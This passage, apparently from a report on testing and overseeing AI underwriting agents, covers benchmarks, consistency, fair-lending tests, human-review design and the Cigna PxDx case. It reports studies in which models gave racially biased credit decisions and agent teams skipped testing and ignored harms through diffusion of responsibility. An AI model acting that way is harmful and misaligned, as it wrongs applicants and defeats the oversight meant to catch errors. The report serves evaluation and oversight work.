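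In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at the AI company Snorkel AI tested agents in whole conversations. They worked with professional underwriters to build a fictional insurer with its own rules, nine database tables and several tools that were easy to confuse. A language model played an underwriter who revealed at most two facts at a time, so the agent had to ask for what it needed. On 300 tasks, such as deciding whether a business qualified for cover or which deductible to offer, 13 models scored between 30 and about 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, and newer models would probably do better.

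Some of the mistakes came from what the models already knew about insurance. When asked to suggest further products, two of OpenAI's smaller models responded 58 to 66 percent of the time with products that the invented insurer did not sell. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on nearly all tasks with unsurprising answers, but on only 66 percent of those where the insurer's rules made the answer most surprising. A vendor's score on a public test is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle a particular firm's rules.

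The design around a model can matter more than the model. In the small-business insurance test by Richardson and colleagues, the small GPT-4o mini got 85.1 percent of decisions right in the three-agent design, while the much stronger GPT-5.2 got 77.6 percent right in a single call. Even with three agents, GPT-5.2 got only 78.0 percent right when the decision required combining several facts, as with the shop's grocery area. A lender or insurer should test the exact agent it will use, with its own prompt and tools.

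### Predicting the right outcome

A lender may also ask a language model to write the code for a new default model, which the agent would then use as a tool. Code that runs without errors can still predict the wrong thing. Suppose 200 past borrowers looked alike on paper. The lender gave 100 of them a payment holiday, and 5 defaulted. Of the 100 who got no help, 15 defaulted. A model trained on all 200 would predict a 10 percent risk of default for a similar new borrower, but the risk without help is 15 percent.

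The lender's records give E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for a borrower with characteristics X under the lender's past decisions. But the lender wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models distinguish between the two. They prompted 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and job training, and collected 9,240 responses.

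When the request contained no hint, the newer models wrote suitable code in 2 percent of health-care responses, 23 percent of child-welfare responses and 78 percent of job-training responses. Researchers have long used the job-training data to study this problem, which may explain the higher figure. When the request described how help affected outcomes and how people would use the predictions, the newer models wrote suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses.

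In 57 percent of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not account for it. The study did not cover lending, but it also makes sense for a lender to state the target in its request and then read the code. One common fix is to train only on borrowers who got no help. This works only if they were otherwise similar to the borrowers who got help, but loan officers may offer payment holidays mostly to people who seem to be in trouble.

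### Running the same file many times

To measure consistency, a tester runs one file many times and calculates the flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the most common decision. If the bakery gets 17 refusals and 3 approvals in 20 runs, the flip rate is 15 percent. At that rate, two businesses with identical files would get different answers about one time in four, since 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 is about 0.26. A few runs are not enough to detect inconsistency reliably. If an agent gives the less common answer 10 percent of the time, five runs have a 41 percent chance of revealing it, and 20 runs have an 88 percent chance. Testers should concentrate on files near the cutoff, where a small change in cash flow alters the result.

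An agent's wording may vary much more than its decisions. For example, two differently worded memos could both refuse the same applicant. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on three financial tasks (client summaries, database queries and questions about company filings), with 16 runs under each set of conditions. It did not test credit decisions. With the randomness setting at zero, two small models produced identical text every time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5 percent of runs. With so few runs, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.5 to 36 percent. Khatchadourian and Franco work at IBM, which makes one of the two small models.

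Khatchadourian and Franco also counted a factual change only when figures differed by more than 5 percent. A lender would need a tighter limit near the cutoff, because a 5 percent difference would take a business with $26,000 of cash flow down to $24,700, below the $25,000 minimum.

Setting a model's randomness to zero does not always make its answers repeatable. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at that setting gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. The answers varied because the computers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the calculation. A lender therefore has to measure how often the decision changes when the same case is repeated on the service it will use.

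Dsouza and colleagues also ran their insurance tasks up to four times each. The success rate of the two best models fell by roughly 20 percent when every run of a task had to be right. Independent mistakes would have caused a bigger drop, because an agent that is right 90 percent of the time would get all four runs right only 66 percent of the time. The mistakes must have tended to fall on the same tasks, much as in MortarBench. A low flip rate therefore doesn't show that an agent is right, since an agent that wrongly refuses the bakery in all 20 runs has a flip rate of zero.

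### Changing only the name or the neighborhood

To test fairness, a tester copies an applicant's file, changes only a protected trait such as race or a proxy such as a name or neighborhood, and compares the results. If the name changes, it has to change in every document, or the agent may react to the mismatch rather than to the name itself.

Only the pairs with different results show an effect. Suppose 30 of 500 pairs differ. In 24 of them the agent refuses only the version with a name common among Black Americans, and in 6 it refuses only the other version. By McNemar's test, if names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests. The refusal rates for the two versions differ by 18 out of 500, or 3.6 percentage points.

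In an early test, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to get the same approval rate. The approval gap was 8.5 percentage points at average scores and 13.3 at low scores. By the 2025 version, the researchers had found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. They also found gaps when only a name or city hinted at race.

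Bowen and colleagues then told the model to "use no bias". The approval gap disappeared, and the average gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

A later experiment makes that fix look less reliable. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from five states. One version described the actual neighborhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other kept the applicant's finances the same but described a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Three of the models rejected the first version more often, and the gap reached 20.6 points for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York. Instructions against bias did not reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

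The fourth model, Mistral 7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the version in the minority neighborhood. Testers should therefore compare reasons and steps as well as decisions, because an agent might approve two bakeries equally often but ask one owner for three more documents.

It is unclear why the instruction worked in one experiment and not the other. Agarwal and colleagues used small models, which may follow instructions less well. A figure for a neighborhood's minority population may also be harder to ignore than a plain statement of race. Real lenders had refused all 8,373 applications, so the gaps may differ for stronger applicants. A lender can leave the neighborhood figures out of the file, though an agent with web search could still look up the address.

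The evidence on newer commercial models is mixed. When Toles and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 which deposits could be foreign, it flagged none from people with English, Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names in Latin letters. When the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names were in their original scripts, it flagged 70 percent. Keeping only the model's highest-confidence answers reduced this to zero. This evidence concerns flags rather than refusals, but a flag can lead an officer to ask for more paperwork.

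*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with names associated with Black or White Americans. Equal decisions in a paired test do not show that a model is free of internal bias. A model might also pass with one prompt and fail with another, so a lender should repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt.

### Comparing approval rates, and what the law forbids

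Paired tests do not show how real applicants fare. For that, a lender has to compare approval rates. If it approves 45 percent of one group and 60 percent of another, the ratio is

0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. People often apply this threshold to lending, though it was designed for hiring. With 100 applicants in each group, the true gap behind these figures could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29 percentage points. The ratio also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 90 and 95 percent give a ratio of 0.95, but the corresponding refusal rates are 10 and 5 percent, so the lender refuses the first group twice as often.

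A low ratio between two groups' approval rates may come from the applicants' finances, the underwriting policy or the agent. Files marked by expert underwriters help to separate these causes. Suppose the agent approves 45 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other. If the underwriters would have approved the same percentages, the agent is not adding to the gap. If they would have approved 55 and 60 percent, the agent accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points.

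Where the law still recognizes disparate impact, a low ratio can support a claim unless the firm can justify the practice behind it. In the United States in 2026, whether the law recognizes disparate impact depends on the product.

| Product | Does disparate impact apply? |
|---|---|
| Business or consumer loan | No longer under Regulation B, but still under many state laws |
| Mortgage | Not under Regulation B, but still under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws |
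| Insurance | Depends largely on state law |

The pending lawsuit over Regulation B could still change the first two answers. Treating applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected trait remains illegal for every kind of credit, so a paired test is relevant to the bakery's lender. If the agent approves the file under one owner's name and refuses it under another, that is evidence of different treatment. A low approval ratio alone is weaker evidence, but it is an easy way to notice a possible problem.

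### Retesting after every change

A lender should repeat the tests whenever anyone changes the prompt, a tool, the model or the credit policy. The simplest method is to run the same marked files before and after the change and compare the results file by file. If the agent gets 280 of 300 files right before the change and 285 after it, the change may have corrected 15 errors and introduced 10 new ones. Someone should read those 10 files before the new version goes live. The lender should also keep some test files hidden from the people who write the prompt, because they may otherwise adjust it to fit the test.

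Ideally, the vendor's contract lets the lender keep the old model until it has tested the new one. The lender can then run both versions on incoming applications but use only the old version's results. If the vendor cannot hold the model fixed, the lender could run 50 standard files every morning and check whether the results change. This daily check can also catch faults that no test before deployment would have found. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a September 2025 report in which Anthropic traced random errors in Claude's output to a software fault that affected only certain batch sizes.

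The applicants may change even if the agent does not. One common measure of this is the population stability index. An analyst divides a characteristic into ranges and adds up, over all the ranges,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

An index value of zero means no change, and analysts often treat values above 0.25 as a large shift. In CredWise, the index comparing borrowers' use of their credit limits with that in the training years rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. Yet Tiwari found that the importance ranking of the model's inputs was almost identical in both years. Stable explanations therefore do not show that the applicants have stayed the same.

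A lender can apply the same index to the agent's steps. If the agent opened the tax return in 70 percent of runs last month and 50 percent this month, the index is 0.17, and the change would be worth investigating. Early missed payments give some warning about bad approvals. To find bad refusals, an officer can reassess a random sample of refused applications from the original documents, without seeing the agent's memo.

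### Whether agents are more consistent than underwriters

Agents could plausibly treat applicants more evenly than people do. An agent does not get tired, and a tester can give it the same file 20 times without it remembering its last answer. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise similar White borrowers, even when the same loan officer at the same bank handled both. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller racial gaps in access but slightly larger ones in cost.

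But the automated systems that American mortgage lenders mostly use are not language models and do not consider race. An agent that reads the names on bank statements might behave quite differently. Human bias may also be smaller than people often assume. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that applicants' risk explained most of the racial difference in refusals. Risk factors that the researchers could not observe directly explained at least some of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. Bowen and colleagues found a gap several times larger in their experiment, but they had told the model each applicant's race, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

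Consistency also means that a systematic mistake affects more businesses. Suppose 100 sound businesses a year each have a purchase like the bakery's oven, and ten officers share the files equally. If one officer misreads such purchases, ten businesses lose their loans, but if the agent does, all 100 do. But once somebody notices, the lender can fix the agent's mistake for every applicant with one change, while it would have to find and retrain the officer.

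None of these studies gave the same files to both underwriters and agents, which would be the most direct comparison. A lender could run this comparison itself. If five officers each reviewed the same 50 files at 20 minutes a file, the work would take about 83 hours in total. The agent could review each file five times overnight.

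## Making human review able to change the outcome

A lender that has tested its agent knows roughly how often the agent makes mistakes, but someone still has to catch them in real applications. Whether a loan officer can catch them depends on when the file arrives, what it contains and how long the officer has to read it.

### Reviewing each decision or monitoring the system

With human-in-the-loop review, an officer sees the application before the decision takes effect and can still prevent a wrong refusal. Human-on-the-loop monitoring mainly protects later applicants, because the first wrong refusals have usually gone out before anyone sees a pattern.

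Someone monitoring a loan agent looks at overall figures, such as the share of applications it refuses. If refusals jump from 30 to 45 percent the morning after the vendor changes the model, the monitor can suspend the agent within hours. But the oven mistake might never show up this way. If a lender wrongly refuses 100 of its 5,000 applicants a year, its refusal rate is two points too high, but the monitor won't see a jump if the agent has made the mistake since its first day.

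| Case | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery's $80,000 loan | Review | A wrong refusal does serious harm and is hard to take back |
| A $200 increase in a card limit | Monitoring | Mistakes are small, and the applicant wants an answer at once |
| A shop whose grocery area is far below the insurer's limit | Monitoring | A small error in the area would not change the answer |
| A shop whose grocery area is close to the limit | Review | A small error would reverse the answer |
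| Life insurance based on medical records | Review | The applicant may not find another insurer |

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) also puts bank loans in the strictest group, because the model strongly influences the decision and mistakes have serious consequences. It recommends that a loan officer or risk manager make every final decision and be able to pause the system if it turns out to be biased. A lender that reviews every loan still needs to monitor overall results, because a manager who sees results across all loans is better placed to decide on a pause than an officer who sees one file at a time and has little basis for it.

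### Fifty seconds a file

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 decisions a day and has two reviewers who each work seven hours. They have about 50 seconds per file. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, they can review 42 files a day.

| Files reviewed per day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 seconds |
| 300 | 2 minutes 48 seconds |
| 100 | 8 minutes 24 seconds |
| 42 | 20 minutes |

A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute can read 200 words in 50 seconds, which is enough for a short memo but leaves no time to open a bank statement. The lender would need 48 reviewers to give every file 20 minutes.

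More time would not help a reviewer who has only the agent's memo. For the bakery, the memo gives five facts.

| Line in the memo | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Yearly cash flow: $23,000 | Nothing, without the bank statements |
| Yearly debt service: $20,000 | It matches the loan terms |
| Ratio: 1.15 | 23,000 / 20,000 is 1.15 |
| Policy minimum: 1.25 | It matches the policy |
| Recommendation: decline | It follows from the ratio |

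A careful reviewer would confirm four of the five lines and refuse the loan. The mistake is visible only in the bank statements.

A better memo would make the mistake quick to find. The bakery is $2,000 short of the $25,000 minimum, so the answer changes if the agent counted at least $2,000 of one-off purchases as yearly costs. Ordinary code can list the large single payments, with a link from each to its line in the statements. The memo could show the shortfall next to that list. An officer could then spot the oven in a minute or two and phone the owner.

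### Skill, authority and incentives

The officer also has to know what a one-off purchase looks like in a small firm's accounts, a skill people can lose when they stop using it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research finding that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. To keep officers in practice, a lender can have each one underwrite a few files a week from scratch, and also use those files to test the agent.

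Officers need the authority to overrule the agent, and firms tend to assume they have it. TechDispatch (2025), a European data protection bulletin, lists this among common assumptions about oversight that can be wrong. The design of the software often determines how easily officers can use that authority. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation and a manager's signature, an officer with 40 files waiting will mostly agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a documented reason in both cases.

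A lender can unintentionally penalize officers for overruling an AI agent. If it ranks officers by files per hour, those who phone applicants fall behind. An officer who overrules a refusal also takes a personal risk, because their name is on the approval if the borrower later defaults, while letting a wrong refusal stand carries no such risk. Managers could correct for this by judging each override on the evidence the officer had at the time and by rechecking some of the refusals that officers accepted.

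### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act will turn some of these needs into legal duties when its high-risk rules start to apply to consumer credit and to life and health insurance in December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, but the measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

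The article also lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. The examples in the right-hand column are suggestions for a lender and not part of the law.

| Overseers must be able to | For a loan agent, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Seeing test results for each kind of mistake |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | Learning how many known errors they missed last month |
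| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that the ratio depends on how the agent sorted the payments |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Correcting a figure and having the ratio recalculated |
| Stop the system safely | Halting new decisions and holding letters that have not gone out |

Article 14 sets no minimum review time per file and does not require a person to approve each loan. It requires two people to verify a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

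*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional testing methods cannot easily assess compliance with human oversight requirements. An inspector can press the stop button to see whether it works, but cannot observe whether an officer "remains aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough either, because Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. A lender could therefore follow the wording of Article 14 closely and still have officers who miss the system's errors.

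### What happens when people oversee algorithms

Automation bias leads people to make omission errors, where they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, where they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. An officer who never opens the bakery's statements makes an omission error, and one who sees the single payment but still accepts the agent's figure makes a commission error. The effect can be large. Green reports that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

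People also overrule algorithms selectively, and often in the wrong cases. Green describes evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which participants decided pretrial cases with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial gap.

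The largest of these experiments to include lending had 1,411 participants, all human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had them make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias.

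In an earlier summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission research group, reports that the professionals largely ignored the AI's recommendations. If so, automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's advice too readily, was not the main problem, and some of the discrimination may have come from the professionals. In that case, a lender would not have made their decisions fairer by training them to be more skeptical of the AI.

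Other evidence from banks suggests that staff do not always defer to algorithms. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) cites a study at a large bank in which most managers did not change their beliefs about loans after seeing an algorithm's predictions. Human involvement sometimes works well. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which bankers had the final say over AI investment advice. It did not find the inefficient overruling that critics had feared. Green also cites *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

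Much of this research asks people to judge predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. The officer can find out much more easily whether the bakery will buy another oven next year, by asking the owner. Reviewers may therefore do better on mistakes in documents than these experiments suggest, as long as they have the documents and a reason to open them.

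### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

A restriction on solely automated decisions gives agencies a reason to add a person who approves everything, which is close to the problem the court faced in SCHUFA. Reviewers who do have discretion often use it to make harmful overrides. None of the policies define "meaningful" oversight, and the usual aids can make oversight worse. In several studies, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong.

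Green's second objection is that oversight policies make bad systems look safe. An agency can adopt a faulty tool because a person will check it, then hold that person responsible when the check fails, much like the loan officer in the moral crumple zone. On this view, an agency that doesn't trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. A lender that knows its agent misreads one-off purchases, such as an oven, should likewise fix how the agent sorts payments before asking officers to catch its mistakes.

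Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get the public's approval. The aim is not to remove people from these decisions. Private lenders have no equivalent of public approval, but they can produce the evidence. A lender could take files with known mistakes and compare how the agent alone, officers alone, and officers with the agent perform on them. If officers with the agent do no better than the agent alone, the review adds cost and delay without adding protection.

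### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A doctor's sign-off may involve very little review, as a process at the health insurer Cigna shows. In 2023 the nonprofit news organization ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, software that compares the treatment on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis. When the two did not match, company doctors had to sign off. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

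Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna also expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, which means appeals would have revealed few of its mistakes.

Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation and said that PxDx used neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In a longer reply, Cigna said it used the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients had already received. It said it paid 94 percent of these claims automatically and that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It also said that most patients paid nothing extra after a denial and that its medical directors had no incentive to deny claims. Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, reported Cigna's position that a physician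 individually reviewed each mismatch, with no more than 50 sent at a time.

Cigna's reply makes the harm look smaller but does not explain how a doctor could review a claim individually in 1.2 seconds. The 94 percent figure covers claims that no doctor needed to see. The limit of 50 also fits the former doctor's account that clearing 50 claims took about ten seconds.

Patients sued in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) narrowed the case but let part of it continue. The judge found no genuine dispute that PxDx had never reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. But taking the allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, the judge wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee the algorithm. California law requires a qualified professional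 to make such denials.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, both sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed an October 29 deadline for the two remaining plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

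PxDx matches codes and handles claims, so it is much simpler than an underwriting agent, but it shows why lenders should measure how long officers spend on each file and whether they open the source documents. If the bakery's officer closed the file after eight seconds, the lender should not count that as a review.

### Random deep checks and planted errors

The two reviewers could spend their whole day on 42 of the 1,000 files, chosen at random. If the agent gets 1 percent of decisions wrong, their sample would include at least one wrong decision on about one day in three, and in 88 percent of five-day weeks. Random checks can therefore reveal a recurring mistake fairly soon, but they directly help very few of the applicants affected. Once a reviewer finds the mistake about the oven, the lender has to search its past refusals for similar purchases and reopen those files.

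It would usually make sense for reviewers to split their time between files that look doubtful and a random sample. They could review 32 doubtful files and ten random ones a day. Over 20 working days, the random sample would contain 200 files, with an 87 percent chance of including at least one example of a mistake that affects 1 percent of files. Random sampling can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends rechecking a sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system.

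A lender can test its reviewers by slipping files with known errors into their work, much as airport security adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If an officer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent. The true rate could be from 36 to 81 percent, so lenders would need to combine several months of results before drawing conclusions about one officer.

A lender can learn more about how well an officer reviews files by planting errors in some of them than by tracking the share of decisions the officer overrules. An officer who overrules 2 percent of decisions might be catching every mistake or picking files at random. There seems to be no published trial of planted errors in underwriting, so it is unclear whether they make officers more careful or only measure how careful they are. The lender must remove the files with planted errors before any letter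 goes out. It should also count false alarms, because officers who fear the test may flag everything.

### An independent judgment first

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests having people form their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation. The bakery's officer would sort the large payments before seeing the agent's ratio of 1.15. This addresses anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

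But people may also anchor on their own first answer. The bank managers who kept their beliefs after seeing an algorithm's predictions might have held them even more firmly if they had written them down. The officer's judgment may also be biased, as the Italian and German experiment suggests. When the officer and the agent disagree, a third person could decide from the documents without knowing which answer was the agent's.

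A full independent review takes the officer as long as underwriting the file without an agent. For most files, the lender could ask the officer to judge only the one or two payments that would change the result. It could reserve full blind reviews for a small random sample, which would also show how often officers and the agent disagree.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Another way to use limited time is to accept the results the model is confident about and send the rest to people. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgment matters especially in ambiguous cases.

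*Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (Sachan, Miller and Nguyen, 2025) proposes numerical thresholds for small-business loans. The researchers trained five language models on financial reports to recommend funding or rejecting a business, using 8,400 reports. Three experts judged 70 of the results over three rounds of improvement. The best model, Llama 3 8B, reached an F1 score of 0.816, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms.

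For that model, Sachan and colleagues would accept a result only if its entropy was below 0.164 and its perplexity below 47.824. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.164 bits would mean giving one of them a probability of about 97.6 percent. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each point.

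A lender should not copy these thresholds. Sachan and colleagues describe entropy as running from 0 to 1, yet they report an average of 1.1 for Llama 3, far above the cutoff, so it is unclear how many files would go to the experts. They also did not test whether decisions improved when experts took over the uncertain cases. The models are also small and old, and another model would need different cutoffs.

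The bigger problem is that a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. In MortarBench, keeping only the most confident answers raised the best score by less than three points. If the agent labels the oven a yearly cost with high confidence, the bakery's file will not go to an officer. The rule from the permitted use would send it to one, because ordinary code tests whether any large single payment would change the result.

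Staffing also limits how many files a threshold can send to human review. If 300 of 1,000 daily files are borderline and each takes 20 minutes, the lender needs about 15 reviewers. With two, it would have to handle 258 of them some other way, for example by delaying the files or accepting fewer applications.

Referral may also treat groups unequally. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a model may be less certain about applicants from groups with little data in its training set. An officer may then accept an uncertain refusal that reflects bias, or overrule an uncertain approval out of prejudice, which leaves the applicant worse off than if no one had reviewed the decision. The officer can also help by approving someone the model would have wrongly refused. The paper analyses possible outcomes but does not show how often each occurs, so a lender should compare what happens to referred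 applicants from different groups.

### A second agent as reviewer

A second agent could reread all 1,000 files overnight, which no lender could afford to have people do. How much this helps depends on whether the second agent makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first agent gets 20 decisions wrong and the second catches 80 percent of mistakes, leaving 4. If 10 of the 20 are mistakes that both agents make, the second catches only 8 of the other 10, leaving 12. An agent that reads only the memo would miss the oven for the same reason an officer would.

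Adding agents can also weaken checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two software tasks and on writing consulting proposals. In one task, the agents built a tool to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

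With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's tool had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In the second software task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished tool, notice the harm or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviors. The explanation fit the news recommender less well.

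Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions emphasized safety. The most reliable fix was to combine a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it.

None of the tasks involved lending, and all the models were Claude models. Because the two goals conflicted, a lower score also means the team gave more weight to cost, which is different from misreading a document. Richardson and colleagues, by contrast, got better insurance decisions from three agents, but one of them was assigned to check calculations.

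For the bakery, this suggests giving the second agent responsibility for the whole result. It would start from the bank statements, without seeing the first agent's memo, and could send the file to an officer if its cash flow figure differed from the first agent's. Running it on another company's model might reduce the mistakes the two agents share. The lender should test this arrangement with planted errors too, because two agents that agree can make an officer more confident in a wrong answer.

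### Why a person at every step can make matters worse

Some firms may want a person to approve each of the agent's steps. With twelve steps per file, 1,000 applications a day would need 12,000 approvals, and the two reviewers would have 4.2 seconds for each.

Reviewers also introduce mistakes of their own. Let e be the share of decisions the agent gets wrong, c the share of those that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

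c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the agent gets 20 of 1,000 clear files wrong. A hurried reviewer corrects half of these but also overturns 2 percent of the 980 right decisions, or about 20, so the lender ends up with about 30 wrong decisions instead of 20. To reduce the number of errors, the reviewer would have to overturn less than about 1 percent of the right decisions. On borderline files, where the agent might be wrong 15 percent of the time, a reviewer who still corrected half the errors would help as long as they overturned less than 8.8 percent of the right decisions.

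A lender might still want review on clear files if wrong approvals cost much more than wrong refusals, or if applicants value having a person look at their case. But it should not assume that more sign-offs mean fewer mistakes, since reviewers may be less careful with a file that several colleagues have already signed off.

The officer's time is better spent where it can change the result. For the bakery, that is right after step 4, when the agent has sorted the payments but not yet calculated the cash flow. An officer who spent five minutes reviewing the statements at that point could reclassify the oven as a one-off purchase, and the ratio would be 1.35.

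## Giving applicants reasons and a way to contest

If no officer notices the mistake about the oven, only the bakery's owner can still correct it. The owner knows that the bakery won't buy another oven next year, but can't see that the agent assumed it would. Whether the owner finds out depends on what the lender has to disclose.

### What an American lender must tell the bakery

Under Regulation B, a lender must notify the applicant after an adverse action. Adverse actions include a refusal, or an offer of substantially less money or worse terms that the applicant does not accept. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets out the duties, which vary with the applicant.

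| | Consumer | Business with revenue of $1 million or less | Larger business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days after a complete application | 30 days after a complete application | A reasonable time |
| News of the refusal | In writing | Orally or in writing | Orally or in writing |
| Reasons | With the refusal, or on request within 60 days | The same, but the lender may explain the right to ask when the business applies | In writing, if the business asks in writing within 60 days |

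If the bakery had sales of $400,000 last year, the middle column applies. The lender could then refuse the application by phone, provided the application form had explained how to ask for reasons. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may also give the reasons orally.

A lender's 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision start once it has all the information it normally considers. An agent makes that date less clear because it may open the tax return for one applicant and not for another. A lender can avoid this problem by listing the minimum required documents in the agent's permitted-use statement and counting from the day the last one arrives.

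The reasons given must be specific and must be the main ones for the decision. A lender cannot cite only its internal policy or a failing score. The CFPB advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that each must accurately describe a factor the lender actually considered. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

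Regulation B also treats credit scoring systems differently from judgmental systems, which the CFPB defines as any way of evaluating applicants other than a statistically sound credit scoring system. The agent in the bakery example was not built by comparing the records of good and bad borrowers, so it is almost certainly a judgmental system, even though it is software. The reasons must therefore relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If the agent decides alone, no person makes the decision. If an officer decides after reading only the memo, the officer has reviewed a ratio but not the payments behind it.

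A lender could not use that gap to avoid giving reasons. The law covers every method of evaluating credit, according to the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. This most naturally means that the lender must report the factors the agent used. When a lender combines a score with judgment, the reasons must come from the part the applicant failed. The bakery owner's credit score was good enough, so the letter should cite cash flow and leave the score out.

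### Notices about credit reports, and the gap for insurance

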